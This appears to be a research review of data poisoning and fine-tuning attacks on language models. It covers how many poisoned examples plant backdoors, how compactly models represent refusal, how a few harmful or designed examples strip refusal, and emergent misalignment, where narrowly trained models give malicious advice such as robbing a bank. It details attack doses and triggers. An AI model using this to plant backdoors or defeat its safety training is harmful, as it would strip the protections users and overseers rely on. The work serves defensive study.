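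| Held fixed | Number of poisons | Copies of each text, and model size | Number of poisons, and model size |
| Clean data | 6 to 260 billion tokens, usually with model size rising in step | 100 or 500 billion tokens | 0 to 100,000 examples |
| Its relation to the insertions | Almost none of it contained the trigger | Matching documents removed | Same task, without the trigger or trait |
| Effect of more clean data | Almost none | Weaker memory | Stronger backdoor |

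Concept density can reconcile some of these findings, though this is an interpretation that none of these teams tested. An invented trigger is a concept with no clean examples for the poisons to outweigh, however large the corpus. The number of poisoned examples needed is then the number it takes for the model to learn the association.

For a concept with clean examples, the attacker must also outweigh those examples. A simple model of the number of poisons needed is m + r·C, where m is the minimum for learning anything at all, C is the number of clean examples that bear on the target, and r is a ratio that depends on the attack. For an invented trigger, C is close to zero, so the number needed stays constant at about m. In the Nightshade experiments on image generators, C was in the thousands and r was about 2%, so the number needed rises linearly with C.

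The table below applies this rule to an invented case in which m is 200, r is 2% and the existing concept appears in one document in 100,000.

| Corpus (documents) | Clean documents on the existing concept | Poisons needed for an invented trigger | Poisons needed for the existing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | 200 | 220 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 200 | 2,200 |

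In the smallest corpus, the existing concept is almost as easy to attack as the invented trigger. Making the concept rarer would hardly help the attacker, because most of the poisons are needed for the model to learn the attack at all. In the largest corpus, attacking the concept takes eleven times as many poisons as the invented trigger does. If this is right, the number of poisons needed for a backdoor whose trigger is a common word should not stay constant as the corpus grows, since a larger corpus would contain more ordinary uses of that word.

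The regression account is also consistent with the number of poisons needed staying constant as the corpus grows. When matching clean data is plentiful, L is close to its limit, which depends only on the number of poisons. Even the smallest corpus that Souly and colleagues used held billions of tokens of ordinary text without the trigger, which may already have provided all the contrast a model could use. If so, adding more would not change the backdoor's strength. The fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues would differ because they started with no clean data.

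Another result from Souly and colleagues suggests that relevant clean data weakens a backdoor much more than unrelated data does. They fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples in which the user asked a question in German and the assistant answered in English. This cut the rate of switching to German almost to zero. By contrast, 1,700 updates of ordinary pretraining, or about 1.7 million passages of text, had weakened the backdoor only slowly. The two kinds of training used different settings, so these numbers are not directly comparable. The fine-tuning examples did not contain the trigger but contradicted the behaviour it produced, so clean examples of the behaviour may need to count towards C as well.

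Clean data is more likely to contradict a poison that has no invented trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments that used inserted public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. A model with 65 million parameters favoured the intended entity 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 73.9% when it made up 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in poison made the shift about six times as large. The effect grew gradually over this range, whereas the gibberish backdoor appeared abruptly after a certain number of poisons. But the number and the share of poisons rose together, so these figures do not show which mattered.

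General damage to a model is the opposite extreme from an invented trigger, because almost every clean document helps to teach ordinary language. C is then close to the whole corpus, and the poison-to-concept ratio is nearly the same as the poison share. Halder and colleagues derived a power law for such damage that also roughly fitted their language models, and the larger models were more sensitive. They proved that if training responded smoothly to the poison, the damage would generally follow the square of the share, so diluting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They propose that this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data, so a learner that discounts extreme examples to limit the poison's influence also loses some of that information.

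### Why did the inserted passages fade?

This interpretation does not explain the dilution that Wei and colleagues found. They had removed documents that matched their insertions, so the larger corpus should have contained little text to counteract them, as with an invented trigger. Yet the models trained on more text memorised less of the inserted text.

One possible reason is that the model forgets a passage between copies. Training used the same batch size for both corpora, so it took 48,000 updates on the smaller one and 238,500 on the larger. A passage with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 updates in the smaller corpus and once every 15,000 in the larger, where the model also had longer to forget it after the last copy. But the attack in the gibberish experiment worked on both the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, even though the poisons were also spread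 out. With 250 poisons, one appeared about every 48 million tokens for the smaller model and about every billion tokens for the larger.

Models may forget a trigger more slowly than a passage. Ordinary training text rarely contains the trigger, so few later updates would change what the model has learned about it. A passage of ordinary English uses words that appear in almost every batch, so later training keeps changing how the model predicts them. The passage is also harder to learn, because the model has to store a long sequence of words, whereas each of the 250 poisons taught the same simple rule. Neither team measured how much these differences matter.

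The two teams also tested different doses. Wei and colleagues tested a range of repetitions and found dilution where models had not fully memorised the passages. At 256 copies, close to the 250 poisons that were enough for the backdoor, the prediction-error test identified passages from little-read books almost perfectly in models of both sizes, even with 500 billion tokens of training data. Had they tested only that dose, they could easily have missed the dilution. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 poisons, which always failed, and 250, which always worked. They could therefore have missed a moderate increase in the minimum within that range, especially where larger models offset it.

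Most poisons aimed at a fact would consist of many differently worded documents, not copies of one text. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded biographies. Given a biography with one detail missing, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. But they used the reworded biographies only with the 100-billion-token corpus, so the experiment does not show whether facts learned from varied documents fade in a larger one.

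## Is refusal a sparse concept?

How easily someone could poison refusal depends partly on how many clean examples support it. People could call refusal sparse for three reasons. The training data may contain few examples of it, those examples may cover some topics and languages thinly, or the model may carry it out with only a few internal components. Only the first two reasons concern concept density, because a model could learn a behaviour from millions of examples and still carry it out with only a few components.

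### Safety examples in open post-training sets

Outsiders cannot count the refusals in the training data of most commercial assistants. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus among the models whose developers publish nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 among those released with their parameters but not their data. Counting requires a fully open model, and the best public counts come from two projects at the Allen Institute for AI, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents the post-training of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Much of that data was reused in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 has two main versions: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first.

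Both projects list the same three datasets under safety. The table adds them up for each stage of training.

| Model | Stage | Safety examples | All examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3 | Preference tuning (available pool) | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
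| Olmo 3 Instruct | Preference tuning | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Supervised fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think | Preference tuning | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |

By these counts, safety is not a rare subject in post-training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct has slightly more safety examples than science examples, and about a third as many safety examples as coding examples. Safety looks rare only when compared with pretraining data, since the Olmo 3 pretraining mix had roughly 35,000 documents for every safety example.

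In the table, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct have almost the same number of safety examples for fine-tuning, but safety's share is less than half as large in Olmo 3 Instruct because the rest of the set grew. If the poison-to-concept ratio determines how many poisons an attack needs, an attack on refusal would need about the same number in both.

However, many of these examples are not refusals. One of the three sources, WildGuardMix, comes from *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) and was built to train a moderation tool. Its 86,759 training items include both harmful and benign requests, and both refusals and compliant answers. Another source, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat the model as a person. It also contains harmless requests that resemble these, to discourage the model from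 refusing too much. The number of refusals of harmful requests is therefore lower than the totals above, perhaps by a large factor. The published tables don't show how much lower, because they break the examples down by source, not by harm category or by whether the assistant refused.

Some refusals also fall outside the safety category. Olmo 3's data for teaching models to use software tools includes cases where the assistant declines because it lacks the right tool or enough information. And some clean examples may weaken refusal. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that a safety classifier flagged 2.6% of samples in the Tülu data as unsafe, and 0.9% in SmolTalk, another open dataset. Some of these were probably false alarms, since one was an ordinary answer to a medical question. But any in which the assistant helped with something it should have declined would have this effect.

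Lambert and colleagues tested what each part of the data contributes by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the full set, then repeating the training with one part removed at a time. Without the safety datasets, the average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The safety score was 93.5 without the mathematics data and 95.2 without 100,000 real users' chats. Clean examples of other skills apparently do little to support refusal, so they probably do little to protect it from poisoning.

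But the model scored 74.7 without any of the safety datasets, so much of the behaviour came from somewhere else. The remaining chats may contain refusals, and the pretrained model may already have tended to refuse.

Later training stages can also change safety behaviour without data labelled as safety. Ettinger and colleagues listed no safety dataset among the prompts for reinforcement learning, but when they extended that stage for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which includes safety examples, so they may include a few safety prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's safety score instead fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during preference tuning, even though safety prompts made up a larger share of the prompts for that stage.

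### Do models refuse before post-training?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that refusal comes only partly from post-training, though it is often treated as something that post-training adds. They gave harmful and harmless requests to models that had only been through pretraining, presenting each as the start of a conversation with an assistant. On average, these models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The versions trained for chat refused 90% and 3%, respectively.

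One explanation is that recent pretraining data contains text written by chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its refusals soon spread across the web. A model trained on that text could learn, without any safety training, how an assistant typically responds to a dangerous request. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because models trained on older data also refuse some requests. In a comment on the post, a team member reported that Pythia 12B, trained on a dataset that predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all the harmful requests, though some of these refusals looked more like incompetence than caution.

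Nobody knows how many pretraining documents teach refusal. If one in 100,000 Olmo 3 pretraining documents showed an assistant or a person declining a harmful request, there would be about 39,000 of them, the same order of magnitude as the number of safety examples in post-training. The experiments with image generators suggest that these early examples would offer some protection against later poisoning, but less per example than clean examples in the same training stage as the poison.

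How sparse refusal is in pretraining data depends on the developer, and some now add refusals deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a related method that inserts reflections on safety into pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, a test designed to elicit harmful text succeeded 9.9% of the time on an ordinary model, 2.9% on a model trained with the reflections, and 1.0% on a variant.

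### How compactly models represent refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suggested that refusal depends largely on one direction inside a model. At each layer, a model represents the text it has processed as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. The researchers studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and strongly affected refusal. Suppressing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the benefits of yoga.

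They also found the direction in models that had only been pretrained, but reported that those models did not refuse. Kissane and colleagues later found that such models often did refuse. They concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in two of the models they studied, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. They found evidence against this for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT.

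In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A pretrained model also became much safer if its answer began with a standard refusal, because it then tended to keep refusing.

Neither result measures concept density. Arditi and colleagues changed the activity of finished models and did not vary the number of refusals in training. Their result shows that a small change inside a model can disable refusal, but not how many training examples would produce that change.

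Later work has also complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found regions of directions that control it, with up to five independent dimensions in every model tested. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse without changing their judgement of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the two are separable and proposes training that links them.

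Separating harm from refusal makes it easier to decide what counts as an example of refusal. A newspaper article about the damage done by a poison gas can teach a model that the gas is harmful, but it does not show an assistant declining to help. Pretraining data contains a vast amount of text about harm and probably far fewer refusals, so the two concepts may differ greatly in density. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the models' internal judgement of harm. One reason could be that models learn this judgement from much more data, though the researchers did not test this.

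*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour in three open models. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds were clearly distinct. In one model, the similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The effects differed mostly in the style of refusal, such as a legal disclaimer or an expression of confusion.

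An analysis that broke the models' activity into many simpler features found a small core shared by the different kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one style or subject. Suppressing a direction in a model's activity estimated from all 11 kinds together removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Suppressing a direction estimated from a single kind usually removed far fewer. Refusal therefore seems to combine a common mechanism with many specialized parts, at least in these models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

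### Coverage of languages and topics

Even a large set of safety examples can leave gaps. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that three open models refused harmful requests much less often in languages with little training data than in languages with a lot. This sometimes happened even when the models' internal activity still marked the request as harmful.

That pattern is consistent with thin coverage in safety training, but it doesn't show that thin coverage is the cause. A model also understands less of a language it has rarely seen, and the languages differ in script and in their similarity to English. The finding that some models recognise the harm but do not refuse is more suggestive, because it means that poor understanding cannot explain every failure. A model's knowledge of harm can carry over to a language in which it has not learned to refuse reliably.

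Gaber and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts, which transferred poorly between languages unless the model represented them in a shared way. If English refusals do little to teach refusal in another language, refusal in that language may have only a few effective clean examples, however large the whole safety set is, and so might be easy to poison. But if the model already fails to refuse in that language, poisoning would change little.

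Coverage by topic is harder to judge, because the published tables for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do not show how many refusals on each subject the models saw in training. A test would compare that number with how often a model refuses requests about the subject. The specialized features that Joad and colleagues found suggest that some of what a model learns about refusal does not transfer to other subjects. With a rare hazard, the model may also fail to recognize that a request is dangerous, or may recognize it without having learned to decline requests of that kind.

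Models also differ in how reliably they refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested released chat models from several developers and found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The developers have not disclosed their safety data, so we cannot tell whether this model was trained on fewer refusals or learned less from them.

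### Shared support and shared weakness

Refusal is one behaviour applied to many subjects, so its examples may support one another. A refusal to help with fraud could strengthen the model's tendency to refuse requests about malware. The Lethal Dose Conjecture allows for this kind of pooling. But the pooling that protects refusals on each subject could also expose them all to poisoning, since a change to the shared part would spread.

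A rough calculation shows how these effects oppose each other. Suppose a training set contains 50,000 refusals, spread evenly over 100 harmful subjects, and an attack needs 200 poisoned examples plus 2% of the number of clean examples relevant to its target. These are the same illustrative values used in the earlier comparison of an invented trigger with an existing concept, not measurements of refusal.

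| Attacker's aim | If each subject is learned separately | If all refusals support one another fully |
|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals on one subject | 210 poisons | 1,200 poisons |
| Stop refusals on all 100 subjects | 21,000 poisons | 1,200 poisons |

Sharing refusal across subjects makes it nearly six times as hard to remove on a single subject, but more than 17 times as easy to remove everywhere. It also makes a narrow attack more likely to have side effects, since weakening refusal on one subject would weaken it on the others.

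Real models probably fall between the two columns. The shared core that Joad and colleagues found is evidence for pooling, but the specialized features and the gaps between languages are evidence against complete pooling. The calculation also assumes that poisons compete with clean refusals in the same stage of training. If someone fine-tunes a finished model, the poisons face no such competition unless the new data includes refusals, so the 50,000 clean examples might offer much less protection.

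Refusal can be taught with few examples, which is the best argument that it can also be changed with few. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, to the data for fine-tuning LLaMA, an early open model. This made the models substantially safer with little loss of general ability. A few hundred examples cannot cover every harmful subject, so the models must have generalized from the ones they saw.

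*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an even more minimal approach, which trains a model only on answers, without the requests that prompted them. The experiment added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data, each explaining why the request was unsafe, to sets of 1,000 ordinary answers. The models learned to recognize and reject unsafe requests, although this training included no requests. This suggests that pretraining had already taught them much of what they needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

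Small amounts of data can therefore help defenders as well as attackers. A developer who finds that a model has stopped refusing may not need another 100,000 examples to restore the behaviour, especially if the model still recognizes harm. But Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety training built into its pretraining, declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style. It also refused to design an advertisement for diapers because it would not help with children's products. Lambert and colleagues found that harmless lookalike requests helped prevent such mistakes, so a developer who wants to make refusal denser in the training data also has to add examples of when not to refuse.

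## How few examples weaken refusal and other safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning can undo refusal with far fewer examples than developers use to teach it. Tülu 3's developers included about 111,000 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the 8-billion-parameter version after preference tuning and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from at least 99% to at most 6%.

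However, those 100 examples were the entire new training set. When poisoned examples are only part of a larger set, the number an attacker needs depends on whether the attack uses a trigger, and perhaps on how many refusals the set contains.

### A backdoor that switches off refusal

Souly and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They fine-tuned the model on mixtures of poisoned examples, harmless instructions, and refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

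The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation that gives the success rate as 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p), where n is the size of the fine-tuning set and p is the number of poisoned examples. By this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000, even though the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.03%. They caution that other equations could fit the same range of data.

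The models behaved normally without the trigger. One model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. It also refused 39% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 6% for the original model. Most of that increase probably came from fine-tuning, because a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples refused 29%.

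Dataset size also had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, though this older OpenAI model took more of them than Llama. Souly and colleagues could not determine why it took more, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works in detail. One possibility is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. When they planted a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number therefore depends on how a developer trains the model.

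### Why these experiments do not test concept density

Every set that Souly and colleagues used to plant the backdoor against refusal had as many clean refusals as poisons. The harmless instructions outnumbered both, but they were not examples of refusal. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data gives almost no protection, but it does not show whether 3,000 refusals would have protected the model from 30 poisons.

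The ratio of poisoned examples to refusals was always one, yet the success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples. This rules out the simplest version of the ratio hypothesis, in which only the ratio within the fine-tuning set matters. The rise would make sense if the model needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to learn the trigger.

There is also reason to doubt that more refusals would stop a backdoor. A refusal without the trigger does not contradict a poisoned example that contains it. It might even help the model learn that the trigger is what matters, as Clarke and colleagues found with other clean data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a different hidden behaviour and varied the numbers of poisoned and matching clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour, while the clean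 examples mainly kept it from appearing without the trigger. For refusal, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes experiments with 5 to 250 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000 to 10,000, but these again used equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals.

### What happens when the number of refusals varies

An older experiment did vary the number of refusals, for an attack without a trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples together with 0, 10, 50 or 100 refusals from the safety data released by Bianchi and colleagues. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the most harmful score, which was 1.8% for the original model.

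| Harmful examples | Clean refusals | Harmful examples per refusal | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 91.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 23.0% |

Adding refusals to the training data clearly protected the model, and most of the benefit came from the first 50. Refusals also helped on a smaller scale, against ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but still weakened refusal. When the model was trained on these ten alone, 87.3% of its answers received the most harmful score. Adding three refusals reduced this to 43.3%, and adding ten reduced it to 13.0%.

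Qi and colleagues also planted a backdoor by training a model on 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% of requests without it. When they used the same numbers of examples but left the trigger out of the poisoned ones, the rate was 23.0%. Refusals therefore seem to protect much better against a general attack on refusal than against a backdoor, as one would expect if clean examples help only when they contradict the poison. The comparison is rough because it rests on a few training runs of one model.

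This is the most direct evidence that refusal is harder to poison when the fine-tuning data contains a higher proportion of refusals. But Qi and colleagues did not vary the number of harmful examples as well, so the results do not show whether an attacker facing ten times as many refusals would need ten times as many poisons. Adding refusals also lengthened the training, and they did not test the effect of adding the same number of harmless examples on other subjects instead.

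More recent results are less encouraging. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports adding 500 safe examples to a fine-tuning set in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 84.5 on one test of harmful behaviour, but 46.0 and 15.7 on two others. The paper describes the 500 examples as an extra 10%, so there was probably about one for every harmful example, the same ratio that greatly reduced harm in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The safe examples came from a different dataset, and a safe answer need not be a refusal, so the kind of safe example may matter as well as the number.

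### Losing refusal after fine-tuning on harmful examples

Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples and no refusals in the data. The share of answers with the most harmful score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. With 100 examples, it reached 91.8%. Llama 2 7B, an open model, was somewhat more resistant to ten examples, with its share rising from 0.3% to 50.0%. With 100, it reached 80.0%.

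Newer open models have not been much harder to change. Lee and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5 families. Before this training, the models refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests, and after training on 100 harmful examples, none refused more than 6%. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Safety at One Shot*. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% for a Mistral model and from 12.1% to 98.8% for a Qwen 2.5 model.

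Image generators were similarly easy to poison, even after pretraining on hundreds of thousands of clean examples of each concept. If every safety example in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning counted as a clean example of refusal, the poison-to-concept ratio in the attack by Lee and colleagues would be about 0.1%. But the new training set contained none of those examples, so nothing in it counteracted the harmful ones. Earlier refusal training seems to offer little protection once a developer or attacker trains the model on data without refusals.

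Results differ on how much harmless data protects a model from an attack without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with mathematics problems, and the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was still 93.6%. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a much weaker effect for a Llama 3 model of the same size. It used a set of 1,000 examples that also included mathematics problems. The model's harmfulness score was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 with 100, 57.3 with 300 and 71.3 with 500. The two experiments used different tests and training procedures, so dilution may not explain the difference. The second also kept the total fixed, so its results cannot separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share of the data.

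### Losing refusal without any harmful examples

Refusal can also weaken when the new data contains no poison. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of the model's responses given the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2 showed smaller increases. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more.

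In a more extreme case, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised models' attack success rates from near zero to as high as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in one comparison, so the models had not simply stopped working.

These losses are hard to call poisoning. An attacker normally has to teach the model something false or harmful that outweighs the clean examples, but here the data contained neither harmful requests nor refusals. The losses also do not seem to come from a few unusual examples acting as accidental poisons. Guo and colleagues compared examples whose updates conflicted most with safety, examples whose updates conflicted least, and random examples, and all three groups did comparable damage.

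The models also seem to retain much of what they need to refuse. Guo and colleagues cut attack success by 50% without further training by starting the model's answer with a standard refusal. Zhang and colleagues restored safety by fine-tuning damaged models on a single well-chosen refusal, repeated ten times. For the models trained on 100 harmful examples, this reduced attack success to 0% for Llama, 16.4% for Mistral and 10.0% for Qwen, all slightly below the original rates. The harmful training had apparently disrupted the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it, without erasing either ability.

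Refusal may therefore be fragile for reasons unrelated to the number of clean examples that taught it. An experiment that measures how easily refusal can be poisoned needs a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three harmless datasets raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B to between 7.6% and 30.9%, compared with 95.5% for 100 harmful examples. Most of the damage from the harmful examples therefore came from their content. In Guo and colleagues' worst case, harmless data did almost as much damage as harmful data did elsewhere, so poisoning could have added little.

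The size of the effect depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters instead of the whole model, reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that ordinary harmless fine-tuning left Llama 3.1 8B with a safety score of 88.5%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples that also had no harmful content, but were designed to weaken refusal, reduced the score to 33.7%. The second set counts as poison because its maker chose the examples for their effect, although a filter for harmful text would not catch them.

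*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes another set of harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal. When they made up a small share of a 1,000-example training set, their effects were weak or inconsistent, so ordinary data could dilute them. But once they had a strong effect, ordinary data did not reliably reverse it. Adding 2,000 mathematics problems lowered the attack success rate the most, but only to 56%, compared with 2% to 3% without the designed examples.

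Fine-tuning on harmless database queries also weakened refusal in a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks on the model rose from zero to 12.4%. The rate fell back to zero after they fine-tuned the model further on ten safety examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepted.

Adding refusals to harmless data helps, but only up to a point. Qi and colleagues reduced the rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8% by adding 250 refusals to Alpaca, but with 1,000 refusals the rate was still 22.1%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 refusals reduced attack success by up to 5–9%, and that refusals covering a variety of harms worked best. *DataRx* (2026) reports large gains from a small number of examples in one safety dataset, but adding more sometimes increased attack success.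 It suggests that the models may have learned the particular risks in the examples without learning broader limits. Safer models also generally refused harmless requests more often.

How well the safety data covers a subject could also explain why some kinds of refusal are easier to lose. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. They suggest the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well, but the imbalance could also come from pretraining.

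### Preference data may be harder to poison

Most of these attacks target supervised fine-tuning, where an attacker can supply the exact answer for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and their choices train a separate reward model that scores the assistant's answers. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons therefore controls what the assistant learns only indirectly. Rando and Tramèr expected this attack to be harder than poisoning supervised fine-tuning (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023).

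Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on preference comparisons, which might make it easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite a benchmark that found poisoning attacks on it feasible. But they note that studies of poisoning after pretraining often report only the share of the data that was poisoned, and that none of those they reviewed tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. So a large share in one of these studies would not show that an attacker needs many poisoned examples in a bigger preference dataset.

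Evidence from another kind of reinforcement learning also suggests that earlier safety training can help. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect advice or writing insecure code. The version with ordinary safety training became substantially less misaligned than the one trained without safety data. But in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

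### Narrow bad examples and broad misalignment

Narrow training can also change safety behaviours other than refusal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect.

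Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so training on it makes the model more likely to adopt that character everywhere. They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally questionable speakers in the pretraining data, and could increase or reduce misalignment by strengthening or suppressing that pattern. A narrow set of examples can therefore affect much broader behaviour than the examples cover.

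The effect required a much larger share of bad data than the backdoors did. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 1,500 of the health answers (25%) were subtly wrong, or when 4,500 of the coding answers (75%) were insecure. The internal pattern had already strengthened when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model's answers still passed the misalignment test.

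Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. Their plots show noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and no effect from any mixture of correct and incorrect code. But in their conclusion they warn of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%, which contradicts the plots, so the study is weak evidence for any exact threshold.

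Neither team varied the total amount of data, so the results do not show whether 1,500 bad health answers would still be enough among 60,000 correct ones. Concept density would predict that the bad answers need to make up a high share of the data, since every correct answer also shows the assistant behaving well. Correct answers on another subject also seem to counteract the bad ones. When Wang and colleagues retrained a model that insecure code had made misaligned, 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and about as many examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

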